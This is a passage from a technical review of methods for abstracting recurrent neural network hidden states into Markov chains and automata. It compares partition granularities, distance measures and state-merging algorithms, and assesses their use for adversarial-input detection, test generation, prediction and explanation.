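In the clearest setting, a first-order chain captures most but not all of what two states of history can predict. The last row shows why both gains matter. The extra memory doesn't help there, but this is not much of a success for the first-order chain because the current state hardly helps either. A sequence of independent random labels would produce the same result, since it is also a Markov chain.

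A second-order model also needs much more data. With 40 abstract states, it has 1,600 rows of probabilities instead of 40. It can score worse than the first-order model because most of its rows have too few counts, even if the process has memory. The test is impractical for very fine grids.

### Giving the chain more memory

The simplest remedy is to include recent history in the state. For the repeated digits, the pair of previous and current regions is enough. If the network stayed in "even" on the last step, the last digit was 0, so the network stays again with probability 0.9. If it switched, the last digit was 1, so it switches again with probability 0.9. The four pairs therefore form an exact Markov chain.

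History becomes expensive quickly, however. With 40 regions there are 1,600 possible pairs and 64,000 possible triples.

In some cases, no fixed length of history is enough. When the remainder network reads only 0s and 1s, its chance of leaving the merged region depends on how long it has been there. This chance is 0 after one step in the region, 1/4 after two, 1/3 after three and 3/8 after four, and it keeps rising towards 1/2. A model that uses only the last r steps can't distinguish a stay of r steps from a longer one.

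Causal states avoid a fixed cut-off. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. This is the coarsest grouping that loses no predictive information. Zhang and colleagues take the idea from Crutchfield and Young, and learn approximate causal states from recurrent networks trained to predict the next observation.

They point out that a process may have infinitely many causal states if its underlying state and the next symbol don't determine the next underlying state. The merged remainders have this problem because seeing the network stay in the merged region doesn't show whether it is at remainder 1 or 2, so each length of stay needs its own causal state. If the record also includes the input digits, three causal states are enough, so recording the inputs can make a model smaller as well as more accurate.

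Dong and colleagues use a related idea. They criticise Markov chains such as DeepStellar's for failing to capture how clusters depend on one another over time, and they learn the extra states with an existing algorithm called AAlergia. It works as follows:

1. Arrange the recorded strings of clusters in a tree, in which each node is a history and F is the number of strings that begin with it.
2. Starting from the root, compare each history with the states kept so far.
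3. If a history is compatible with one of them, merge the two and add their counts.
4. Otherwise, keep it as a new state and go on to the histories that extend it.
5. When no histories remain, divide the counts to get transition probabilities.

Two histories u and v are compatible if they end in the same cluster and the following holds for every continuation π:

|P(π | u) − P(π | v)| < √(6ε log F(u) / F(u)) + √(6ε log F(v) / F(v))

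The left-hand side is the difference between the probability that π follows u and the probability that π follows v. The right-hand side allows for sampling error, and a larger ε leads to more merging.

In a small example by Dong and colleagues, the history "a, b" occurs 30 times. The sequence ends there 20 times and continues with "a" 10 times. The history "b, b" occurs 10 times and continues with "a" 6 times and with "b" 4 times. If the algorithm merges the two histories into one state, that state has 40 visits, of which 20 end the sequence, 16 lead to "a" and 4 lead to "b". The probability that "a" comes next is then 0.4 after either history, instead of 0.33 after "a, b" and 0.6 after "b, b".

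Dong and colleagues set ε to 64, which makes the test very lenient. With natural logarithms, a history seen between 2 and about 3,000 times contributes more than 1 to the right-hand side. Since probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the test treats such a history as compatible with any other that ends in the same cluster. For the repeated digits, the probability of staying in "even" is 0.9 after "even, even" and 0.1 after "odd, even". Each history would have to occur about 24,000 times for the test to separate them. With ε = 1, about 200 occurrences of each would be enough.

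By contrast, histories seen only once contribute 0, because log 1 = 0, so the formula is strictest where there is least evidence. This might help explain why the IMDB automaton grew so large. If Dong and colleagues' program follows the printed formula, some of the automaton's states may represent individual reviews rather than real differences in how the network behaves.

State merging can work well on simpler tasks. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used a method based on state merging to extract faithful non-probabilistic automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages. They found that using more data during extraction improved the results.

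With the added memory, one cluster can become several states, so a hidden vector alone no longer identifies the current state. A user has to follow the whole trace from the start to find it.

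## Which distance should decide that two hidden states are alike?

Clustering and state merging both need a measure of how close two hidden states are, and different measures can group the same vectors differently. Suppose a network's output is the sign of the second coordinate of its hidden state, and three of its hidden states are

a = (0, 0.05), b = (0, −0.05), c = (3, 0.05)

The output is positive for a and c but negative for b, so a good partition has to keep a and b apart.

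Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors:

‖h − h'‖ = √( Σ over d of (h(d) − h'(d))² )

Cosine distance compares only the directions in which the vectors point from the origin. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions:

1 − (h · h') / (‖h‖ ‖h'‖)

Variance-scaled distance divides each difference by σ(d), the standard deviation of that coordinate, before squaring:

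√( Σ over d of ((h(d) − h'(d)) / σ(d))² )

For grids, there is also the count of grid steps between two cells that Du and colleagues use in DeepStellar.

The table applies all four to the example. The standard deviations and the grid's bounds come from the three vectors, and the grid divides each coordinate into four intervals.

| Distance | a to b (opposite outputs) | a to c (same output) | Closer to a |
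|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.1 | 3 | b |
| Cosine | 2 | 0.98 | c |
| Variance-scaled | 2.12 | 2.12 | tie |
| Grid steps | 3 | 3 | tie |

Euclidean distance pairs a with b, although they give opposite outputs. Cosine distance correctly pairs a with c, but a and c are almost at right angles. A threshold loose enough to merge them would merge nearly any two vectors less than 90 degrees apart.

Variance scaling stops the first coordinate from dominating the distance, but it doesn't account for which coordinate the output depends on. It can also magnify noise, because a coordinate that varies by a thousandth and affects nothing gets the same weight as one that determines the output.

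The grid produces a tie for a similar reason, since one step is 0.75 long on the first coordinate and 0.025 on the second. Step counts also don't reflect where vectors lie within their cells. Two vectors separated by a single cut are one step apart however close they are, and two nearly identical vectors on opposite sides of a corner in a six-component grid can be six steps apart.

### What PCA can remove

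Projecting hidden states onto fewer dimensions can make two of them nearly identical before any distance is measured. For a, b and c, the first principal component accounts for 99.9% of the variance and nearly coincides with the first coordinate. Projected onto it, a and b are 0.0017 apart, while c is 3 away from both. If PCA keeps only this component, the chain can hardly distinguish a from b, even though their outputs are opposite. Du and colleagues note that their projection ignores differences on the components it drops. The share of variance that PCA retains is therefore a poor measure of how much of the network's behaviour the projection preserves. A better check is to map the projected vectors back to the original space, run the output layer on them and count how many outputs change.

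PCA also subtracts the mean, which moves the origin and so changes the angles between hidden states. With both components kept, the cosine distance between a and b falls from 2 to 0.005 and the distance between a and c rises from 0.98 to almost 2, so a is now closer to b than to c.

### Which distances k-means can use

Ordinary k-means minimises squared Euclidean distance. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first lets it use variance-scaled distance instead. Ginn and colleagues standardise their hidden vectors this way before clustering.

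Cosine distance requires a change to the procedure. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 × (1 − u · v)

so scaling every hidden vector to length 1 makes squared Euclidean distance proportional to cosine distance. The mean of several such vectors is usually shorter than 1, however, so a variant called spherical k-means rescales each centre after every update.

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The median of each coordinate, not the mean, minimises the total distance to the points in a cluster, so a clustering method that uses this distance would need medians as centres. Some distances are given only as a number for each pair of hidden states, with no coordinates to average. For these, k-medoids can use one of the recorded vectors as the centre of each cluster.

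### When direction is enough

Cosine distance suits a linear output layer without bias terms. Such a layer scores label i as r(i) · h, where r(i) is the vector of weights for that label, so doubling h doubles every score and doesn't change which label scores highest. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) found that, in recurrent networks that classify what a user wants, the centres of the clusters of final hidden states pointed in the same directions as the labels' weight vectors.

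The average Euclidean distance from the initial hidden state to these centres grew with the size of the hidden layer. A Euclidean threshold chosen for one network may therefore be wrong for a larger one. However, this evidence concerns the final hidden states, and building a Markov chain also requires grouping the ones in between.

Cosine distance also works well for saturated networks, in which tanh pushes every coordinate close to −1 or 1. The hidden states then lie near the corners of a d-dimensional cube, which are all equally far from the origin, so direction alone distinguishes the corners. Two corners that differ in j coordinates have a Euclidean distance of 2√j and a cosine distance of 2j/d, so both measures rank pairs of corners in the same order.

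Merrill and Tsilivis turn this into a rule for choosing a threshold. Scale the hidden vectors and the corners to length 1, and suppose each hidden vector is within ε of its corner. Two vectors whose cosine distance is at most κ then belong to the same corner if

√κ < √2 × (1/√d − ε)

Their networks had 100 hidden units. With perfect saturation, κ can be anything below 0.02, but with ε = 0.05 it must be below 0.005. Once ε reaches 0.1, the guarantee no longer holds. In practice, they found that a very small κ worked even when they did not measure saturation. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses a similar argument to recover discrete phases from visuomotor recordings of what a machine sees and how it moves. It enforces saturation so that the argument applies.

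Cosine distance fails when a network stores a count in the length of a vector. Suppose an LSTM checks whether a string has as many b's as a's by adding a vector u to its cell state for each a and subtracting u for each b. After three a's the cell state is 3u, and after thirty it is 30u. The cosine distance between these states is 0, although three b's would balance the first string and not the second. When the string is balanced, which is the case the network must detect, the cell state is the zero vector and cosine distance is undefined. The same problem arises in any network with the usual initial state of all zeros.

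Euclidean distance preserves the order of the counts, but a finite partition has to merge some of them. Merrill and Tsilivis cite evidence that LSTMs can count in this way, while simple recurrent networks and GRUs can't.

### Merging within a distance limit

State merging can apply a distance limit without fixing the number of states in advance. Merrill and Tsilivis start from a tree of input prefixes, much like AAlergia's tree of histories, and label each node with the hidden vector the network reaches after that prefix. They merge two nodes if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and if the cosine distance between the vectors is below κ. The condition on outputs prevents a and b from being merged, whatever distance the method uses.

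A distance limit alone doesn't define a partition, because two vectors can each be within the limit of a third but not of each other. With κ = 0.005, vectors up to about 5.7 degrees apart can merge. Suppose three vectors with the same output point at 0, 5 and 10 degrees. The first two can merge, and the merged state keeps the vector of one of them. If it keeps the vector at 5 degrees, the third can also merge, leaving one state. If it keeps the vector at 0 degrees, the third is too far away, leaving two states. Merrill and Tsilivis acknowledge that the order of merging can matter but expect no problem in practice when the merged vectors are nearly identical.

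Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend this method to inputs that are real numbers. They first divide the inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. Prefixes with the same sequence of classes share a node, and each node stores a box, with one interval per coordinate, that contains all their hidden vectors. The merging then works as follows:

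1. Give two nodes a score of 2 if the network accepts at one and rejects at the other.
2. Otherwise, use the cosine distance between the midpoints of their boxes as the score.
3. While some pair scores below a chosen limit, merge that pair and give the new node the smallest box that contains both old ones.

A midpoint describes a box well only when the box is small. For example, a box that runs from −1 to 1 on every coordinate has its midpoint at the zero vector, which has no direction. The boxes of different nodes can also overlap, so they don't partition the hidden-state space. As with the automata of Dong and colleagues, a program has to follow each string from the start to determine the current state.

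Slimi and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on the seven Tomita languages and on seven versions of these languages with numbers as inputs. The extracted automata had one to four states and 100% fidelity. But these networks had learned simple rules almost perfectly, so the results don't show that a cosine limit would work for a speech recogniser or a review classifier. Slimi and colleagues leave real-world tasks to future work.

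### Comparing what the network does

A behavioural distance ignores where two hidden states lie and compares what the network does from each. One way to define it is to feed the same continuation u to the network from both states and average the difference in outputs:

D(h, h') = average over u of |output(h, u) − output(h', u)|

If u is always empty, D compares only the current outputs. This separates a from b and gives a and c a distance of 0. But it would merge remainders 1 and 2 in the divisible-by-three network, because their outputs differ only after another digit, such as a 2. Using all possible continuations would answer Kolen's objection to grouping states by position, but the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so practical methods use only continuations of a step or so, or a sample.

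In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Zhang, Du and colleagues use the network's outputs to choose the number of clusters. After each input element, they record the k most probable labels, in order, and which of t equal intervals between 0 and 1 contains each label's probability. They call this record a decision confidence pattern, and they set the number of clusters to the number of different patterns in the training data.

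For example, an image classifier that has read the top third of a picture might give "7" a probability of 0.52 and "1" a probability of 0.41. With k = 2 and t = 2, the pattern is "7 in the upper half of the probability range, 1 in the lower half". With t = 1, only the order of the labels counts. Zhang and colleagues used k = 2 and t = 1 for a set of news titles with seven labels. Seven labels give 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs, and their example automaton for news classification has 42 states.

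The patterns determine only the number of clusters. The clustering algorithm still groups vectors by distance, so a cluster needn't match a pattern, and vectors such as a and b can end up in the same cluster.

Zhang and colleagues also clustered the output probabilities instead of the hidden states, then built weighted automata and measured fidelity. In some runs they combined each state with the one before it.

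| Tasks | Hidden states | Output probabilities | Hidden states, with previous state | Output probabilities, with previous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten next-symbol prediction tasks | 75% | 62% | 83% | 78% |
| Three artificial languages | 94% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| News titles | 77% | 75% | – | – |
| Toxic comments | 86% | 83% | – | – |

On the prediction tasks, clustering the outputs lowered average fidelity by 13 points, but by only 5 when the model included the previous state. This fits the remainder example, since current outputs can hide differences that matter later and some history can restore them. The loss varied widely between tasks. On two of the ten, fidelity fell from 95% to 61% and 57% without the previous state, while on two others it rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference across all 15 tasks. But their test didn't account for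 which scores came from the same task, so it could easily miss a consistent difference. Clustering outputs has a clear advantage when only the developer can see the hidden states, because outsiders can still use it.

On the news titles, the distance between inputs mattered more than the choice of distance between hidden states. When a state had no recorded transition for a word, Zhang and colleagues used the transitions of whichever word seen in that state had the nearest embedding vector (a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning). With clusters of hidden states, this gave 77% fidelity, compared with 50% when they assigned equal probabilities to all next states.

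### Splitting states by measured robustness

Marble uses its robustness measurements to set the boundaries. Suppose a network reads "that" in a film review and outputs "positive". If "the", "that" and "this" are equally likely as replacements and two of the three give "positive", the robustness at that step is 2/3.

Because robustness depends on the word as well as the hidden state, Du and colleagues build an MDP, not a DTMC. They group words into 3,572 sets of synonyms, use PCA to reduce the hidden vectors and then proceed as follows:

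1. Put all hidden vectors in a single abstract state.
2. For each recorded transition, sample replacement words and record how often the network gives each output.
3. Build the MDP. For each pair of an abstract state and a synonym set, use the average of the measured output probabilities as the prediction.
4. Find a pair for which the mean squared difference between the prediction and the measurements exceeds a threshold θ.
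5. Apply k-means with two clusters to the measured output probabilities of that pair, not to its hidden vectors.
6. Train a support vector machine to predict the cluster from the hidden vector. Split the abstract state along this boundary.
7. Rebuild the MDP and repeat until no pair exceeds the threshold.

In an example by Du and colleagues, an abstract state contains three hidden vectors. Their measured probabilities of "negative" and "positive" are (1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), and the state's prediction is their average, (4/9, 5/9). The mean squared difference from this prediction is 4/81 (about 0.049). This exceeds the example's threshold of 1/27 (about 0.037), so k-means puts the first two vectors in one cluster and the third in another. If the support vector machine separates the two clusters correctly, both new states have an error of zero.

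This method can keep distant vectors together, as it should with a and c, and separate close ones such as a and b. But the support vector machine can draw its boundary using only the components that PCA kept. If the difference between a and b lies in a discarded component, the measurements will show a conflict, but the support vector machine won't be able to separate the two vectors.

Du and colleagues prove that a split never increases the mean squared error on the data used to build the model. This is true of any split, even a random one, because two averages always fit at least as well as one. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether clustering the robustness values helps. They compared Marble with a version that sorts the vectors into two groups at random before training the support vector machine. The table gives the results for an LSTM on the QC dataset (short for question classification,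 although they describe it as news titles). "Missing" is the share of transitions in the test data that the MDP doesn't contain.

| Threshold | Method | States | Missing | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Marble | 1,158 | 45% | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | Random splits | 3,149 | 57% | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | Marble | 864 | 41% | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | Random splits | 2,414 | 56% | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | Marble | 447 | 33% | 0.07 |
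| 1.0 | Random splits | 1,228 | 50% | 0.09 |

(The thresholds can't be on the scale of the printed formula. The mean squared difference between probability vectors and their average is always below 1, so with a threshold of 1.0 the procedure would never split the initial state.)

Loosening the threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 cut Marble's model from 1,158 states to 447 and its missing transitions from 45% to 33%, but raised its test error from 0.04 to 0.07. A coarser model misses fewer transitions partly because it has fewer to learn, so part of Marble's advantage over random splitting could come from size alone. Marble with 1,158 states missed 45% of transitions and random splitting with 1,228 states missed 50%, so at similar sizes the gap is about 5 points, not 11. The relative difference in test error is larger, at 0.04 against 0.09, which suggests that the robustness values help to place the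 boundaries.

The difference in model size was larger on the other two datasets. Random splitting produced 3.6 to 4.9 times as many states as Marble for toxic comments and 5.0 to 6.6 times as many for film reviews. However, Marble took longer to build its models, averaging about 40 minutes for the film reviews, compared with 13 for random splitting.

Nobody knows the true robustness of these networks, so Du and colleagues also tested the estimates by attacking the networks. They replaced the word that Marble rated least robust, the word it rated most robust, or a random word, and counted how often the prediction changed. On QC, they also used ratings from POPQORN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on robustness.

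| Dataset and ratings | Least robust word | Random word | Most robust word |
|---|---|---|---|
| QC, Marble | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| QC, POPQORN | 14.9% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Toxic comments, Marble | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Film reviews, Marble | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Marble's ratings distinguished weak words from strong ones better than POPQORN's, and took 0.03 seconds per sentence, compared with 53 minutes for POPQORN. But the comparison covers only 42 sentences, because POPQORN didn't finish the others within the 12-hour limit. The random baseline in this test chose words at random instead of using the MDPs with random splits. The attacks therefore show that Marble's ratings are useful, but not that they are useful because of how it splits states.

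The same loop could be used to make transition probabilities, rather than robustness, equal within each region, as a DTMC needs. One could apply f to each recorded hidden vector with many sampled inputs and record the share of results that fall in each region. Clustering these shares and fitting a boundary would split regions that violate lumpability. However, every split changes the set of possible destinations, so a region that satisfies lumpability in one round may violate it in the next.

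### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared distance measures for DTMCs by applying several of them to the same hidden states while keeping the number of abstract states fixed. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close, but it changes the vectors being clustered rather than the distance, and it uses weighted automata instead of DTMCs.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) compares two distances between groups of models rather than between RNN hidden states. It groups models trained on different time windows of changing data by fitting a hidden Markov model to their weights. It then measures how well each distance between two groups predicts the performance of models from one group on data from the other. On Fakeddit, a dataset of online posts, performance had a correlation of −0.88 with the difference between the groups' label proportions and −0.62 with the Euclidean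 distance between their centres after PCA and variance scaling. On Yelp reviews, the correlations were −0.41 and −0.29, respectively.

Geometric distance was thus informative but weaker on both datasets. Label proportions have a built-in advantage in this test because changing them can directly affect a classifier's score. The groups also consist of whole models rather than the hidden states of one network, so the result is only weak evidence about which distance would give a better Markov chain.

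## What have these chains been used for, and which granularity worked best?

Wei and colleagues list the main uses of models extracted from recurrent networks as detecting adversarial inputs, generating tests, analysing robustness and repairing errors. Marble, for example, analyses robustness by estimating how well a prediction survives a one-word change. Researchers have also used extracted models to predict a network's output and help people understand its mistakes. Each use needs something different from the partition, so a granularity that works well for one may fail for another.

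### Detecting adversarial inputs

Adversarial changes to a recording can make a speech recogniser transcribe a command while a listener still hears an ordinary sentence. In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues try to detect such inputs with the measure they used to compare the sentences about science and literature. This measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of states both inputs visit divided by the number visited by at least one of them. If one input visits states 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another visits 3, 4 and 5, they share two of five states, so their state similarity is 0.4. Transition similarity is the same ratio for transitions. Neither measure uses transition probabilities, so this detection needs the partition but not the Markov chain built on it.

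The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the suspicious input and record its output.
2. Find reference samples that give the same output. For speech, a text-to-speech engine reads the transcript aloud. For an image classified as a 3, the references are 50 training images of 3s.
3. Average the similarity between the input and its references.
4. Use a linear classifier, trained on genuine and adversarial inputs, to decide whether the average is suspiciously low.

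Du and colleagues made 11 altered versions of each of 100 recordings, so that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed each version as a different command. This took about 12 days on four graphics processors. They trained the detector on eight of the commands and tested it on the other three, along with 300 genuine recordings. For the images, handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, they used three attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts pixels by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error.

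The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random genuine one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

| Grid | Speech, states | Speech, transitions | Image LSTM with FGSM, states | Image LSTM with FGSM, transitions |
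|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 49.8% | 67.7% | 78.0% | 79.8% |
| (2, 20) | 80.9% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| (2, 40) | 81.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| (3, 5) | 69.4% | 85.4% | 87.0% | 85.3% |
| (3, 10) | 89.3% | 85.2% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| (3, 20) | 85.3% | 50.0% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| (3, 80) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| (6, 10) | 75.8% | 50.0% | 89.8% | 86.7% |
| (6, 40) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 85.9% | 92.2% |

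Du and colleagues describe their best results, 89% for speech and 97% for images, as accuracy, but these figures are AUROC, which is a different measure. If the similarity scores of genuine and adversarial inputs followed bell curves of equal width, and the test set had equal numbers of each, an AUROC of 89.3% would correspond to an accuracy of about 81%, and 96.6% to about 90%.

A very coarse grid fails because most recordings visit most of its states, so they all look alike. A very fine grid fails because recordings share too few states. The 100 original recordings together visited about 400 states on the (3, 10) grid but about 23,000 on the (6, 20) grid, or at least 230 each on average. With 1.4 million states available, a synthetic voice reading the same words may not enter any of the same ones. The similarity is then 0 for both genuine and adversarial recordings, every comparison is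 a tie, and the AUROC is exactly 50%, although overlaps too small for the classifier to use could also produce that figure. Transition similarity drops to 0 on coarser grids than state similarity does, because a grid has many more transitions than states.

The image results stay well above 50% even on the finest grid, probably partly because the top rows of an MNIST image are usually blank. The network starts every image from the same hidden state, so two images with blank top rows share their first few abstract states no matter how small the cells are. An attack that changes pixels in the blank margin can change those states. The good results on fine grids may therefore come partly from detecting altered margins, which a program could do more simply by checking for margin pixels that aren't black.

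Length may provide a similar shortcut for speech. A spoken command is usually short, but an adversarial recording of it is as long as the original sentence. Jaccard similarity can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger, so a mismatch in length can lower it regardless of the network's behavior. Comparing each recording's length with that of its transcript would test this.

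Du and colleagues mention a simpler detector that flags inputs whose predicted label has a low probability. They object that it works only for classification, but don't compare it with their method on the digit images, where it would apply. They also picked the best of 13 grids and two similarity measures after seeing the test results, which tends to inflate the best figures.

A finer grid worked better when the two recordings were more alike. In another experiment, Du and colleagues made 10,000 slightly altered copies of genuine recordings, for example by adding noise or changing the volume, and compared each copy with its original. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1, state similarity correlated most strongly with the difference in transcripts on the (6, 10) grid, at −0.54, compared with −0.39 on (3, 10) and −0.06 on (6, 40). A copy follows nearly the same path as its original, so the two still overlap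 enough on a grid that is too fine for comparing a human voice with a synthetic one.

### Generating tests

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have run. DeepStellar applies this idea to the abstract states and transitions:

state coverage = states visited in both testing and training / states visited in training

transition coverage = transitions made in both testing and training / transitions made in training

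The test generator starts with 100 correctly classified images. It picks one, makes a random change such as a rotation or a brightness adjustment, and runs the network on the result. If the network misclassifies the new image, the generator records a failure. If the network is right and the image reaches a new state or transition, the generator queues the image for further changes. It discards all other images. Du and colleagues had used a similar loop for speech in their 2018 work, with eight kinds of change to the audio.

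The table gives averages over five six-hour runs on the (3, 10) grid. The DeepTest tool unrolls the network and tries to activate as many neurons as possible.

| Network | Method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Unique failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | State guidance | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| LSTM | Transition guidance | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| LSTM | Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
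| LSTM | DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |
| GRU | State guidance | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| GRU | Transition guidance | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| GRU | Random | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| GRU | DeepTest | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

State guidance found the most failures on both networks, with 39 times as many as random testing on the LSTM but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU. Higher coverage didn't reliably mean more failures. Random testing covered more transitions than state guidance on both networks but found fewer failures. Transition guidance covered nearly all the transitions but found about half as many failures as state guidance.

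The size of the queue may explain part of this. An image joins the queue only if it adds coverage. The LSTM's state-guided runs visited about 273 states that the original images had not, so they kept at most about 273 new images. Transition guidance added about 5,000 transitions, so it could keep far more images. With a short queue, each image gets more rounds of changes, and the distortions build up. One could test whether coverage itself helps by keeping the same number of new images, chosen at random.

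State guidance found an average of 876 failures per starting image, but many of these may be small variations on one mistake. Developers would learn more from a count of different causes, or from the improvement after retraining on the failures.

A speech experiment shows how granularity affects what coverage measures. Du and colleagues started with 100 original recordings and added either 1,100 adversarial ones or 1,100 slightly altered ones.

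| Grid | State coverage of the originals | With altered recordings | With adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 10) | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| (6, 10) | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| (6, 20) | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |

On the (3, 10) grid, coverage rose just as much for harmless variations as for attacks. The finer grids separated the two, but the adversarial recordings also had larger transcription errors on average. No grid in this experiment was both nearly covered by the original recordings and clearly more sensitive to attacks than to harmless variations.

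### Predicting the output

Prediction is one use that needs the transition probabilities. Dong and colleagues use AAlergia to extract automata that have an end state for each label. To predict a review's label, their method follows the review's clusters through the automaton, then computes the probability of reaching each end state from the last state entered.

Suppose a small automaton has two ordinary states, A and B, with these (invented) probabilities:

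| From | to A | to B | to "positive" | to "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Let a and b be the probabilities of eventually reaching "positive" from A and B. Each equals the average of the probabilities one step later:

a = 0.80a + 0.10b + 0.08

b = 0.15a + 0.75b + 0.01

The first equation simplifies to a = 0.5b + 0.4 and the second to b = 0.6a + 0.04. Their solution is a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, so a review that ends in A is classified as positive and one that ends in B as negative.

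For any number of ordinary states, let Q be the matrix of transitions among them and r the list of their one-step probabilities of reaching the target. The probabilities x then satisfy

(I − Q) x = r

where I is the identity matrix. If the chain can get stuck in a group of states that never leads to an end state, these equations have more than one solution. Model checkers avoid this by first finding all the states that can't reach the target and setting their probabilities to 0.

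In an example by Dong and colleagues, a five-state automaton for film reviews gives a probability of 0.8463 for "positive" and 0.1537 for "negative". A user can repeat the calculation after each word to see which words change the prediction.

This calculation allows for any number of further moves between A and B, but a finished review has no more words. Given that the review ends now, the probability of "positive" is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8 from A and 0.1 from B, rather than 0.6 and 0.4. The predicted labels are the same here, but the extra moves bring the probabilities closer together.

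Dong and colleagues compared their automata with deterministic ones that have one state per cluster and keep only the most frequent transitions. The table shows the fidelity of each.

| Task | Probabilistic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 89% | 64% |
| IMDB reviews | 96% | 62% |

The automaton reads clusters of the network's hidden states, not words, so the network has to process the whole review first. These figures therefore don't show that the automaton can replace the network. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and say the automaton is meant for interpretation.

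Reading the network's trace also makes high fidelity easier to achieve. An automaton with two clusters and five states has only one state for each cluster, so its prediction depends only on the last cluster. The network computes its label from the last hidden state, so good fidelity in this case means only that the two clusters of final hidden states match the two labels. Larger automata can also use earlier clusters, but a useful baseline would be a table that gives each cluster the label the network most often assigns to traces ending there.

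Users of this method choose a target fidelity instead of a number of clusters. The program starts with two clusters, extracts an automaton and checks its fidelity, then adds a cluster and tries again until the automaton meets the target or time runs out. This search finds the smallest number of clusters that meets the target, but not necessarily the smallest automaton, since adding clusters can shrink the automaton.

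With a target fidelity of 99% and a limit of 400 seconds, the probabilistic automata reached 93% fidelity for the LSTM and 92% for the GRU on Rotten Tomatoes test reviews. On IMDB test reviews, they reached 95% and 86%, respectively. An existing method that extracts a deterministic automaton by querying the network with chosen strings didn't finish on either set of reviews, whose vocabularies are very large. On the artificial tasks, its average fidelity was 3.4 percentage points higher than that of the probabilistic automata.

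### Detecting adversarial texts

Dong and colleagues also use these probabilities to detect adversarial texts. If y is the label that the network gives to text x, the score is

T(x) = probability of reaching y / probability of reaching any other label

A low score is suspicious. The reasoning is that attackers usually change a text just enough to push it across the boundary between labels, so the automaton should be less certain about it. The test used 1,000 genuine reviews and 1,000 altered ones from each dataset. (The IMDB test set had only 933 reviews, and Dong and colleagues don't explain where the others came from.)

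| AUROC for number of clusters | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | 57% | 81% | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GRU | 68% | 78% | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 77% | 88% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| IMDB, GRU | 70% | 88% | 92% | 93% | 92% |

Two clusters are too few because the score can take at most four values, one for each combination of final state and label. Moving to four clusters gives most of the improvement. Dong and colleagues found no clear relationship between detection and fidelity, so the rule for reaching a target fidelity may not give the best number of clusters for detection.

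By the same reasoning, the network's own output should be less certain for adversarial texts. Dong and colleagues don't report how well that output probability detects them, so it isn't clear how much the automaton adds.

### Explaining and repairing errors

People trying to understand a network need a partition small enough to read. DeepSeer draws its 40 abstract states as a diagram, labels each with the words that most often lead to it, and lists sequences of states that occur only in misclassified training texts. Wang and colleagues tested it with 28 graduate students, half of whom used DeepSeer and half LIME, a popular tool that estimates how much each word in a text contributed to a prediction.

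The students had 30 minutes to study a network and 10 minutes to explain five of its errors. Those using DeepSeer gave 53 correct insights in total, compared with 21 from those using LIME. On average, DeepSeer users reasonably explained 4.3 of the five errors and wrongly blamed 0.9 words, while LIME users explained 1.9 errors and wrongly blamed 3.5 words. One student using DeepSeer noticed that "football" had led the network towards the label "sports", but "UK" then moved it into a state associated with world news, where it stayed. LIME can't show such a path because it treats each word separately.

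The study doesn't isolate the benefit of the abstract states, because DeepSeer also shows the network's prediction after every word, which requires only the output layer. All 14 DeepSeer users found this feature useful, while 11 found the state diagram useful and four found the diagram at least slightly overwhelming. DeepSeer users also reported more mental effort. Wang and colleagues suggest testing versions of the tool with some features turned off. Two of the researchers judged the students' explanations against their own analysis of the errors, so repeating the study with independent judges would be valuable.

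*RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses abstract states to find training data that might correct an error. It fits a Gaussian mixture, starting with one cluster and adding more until the average stability of the states reaches a chosen threshold. A state's stability is the largest share of its hidden vectors that the output layer gives the same label. If the network labels 70 of a state's 100 vectors "positive" and 30 "negative", the state's stability is 0.7.

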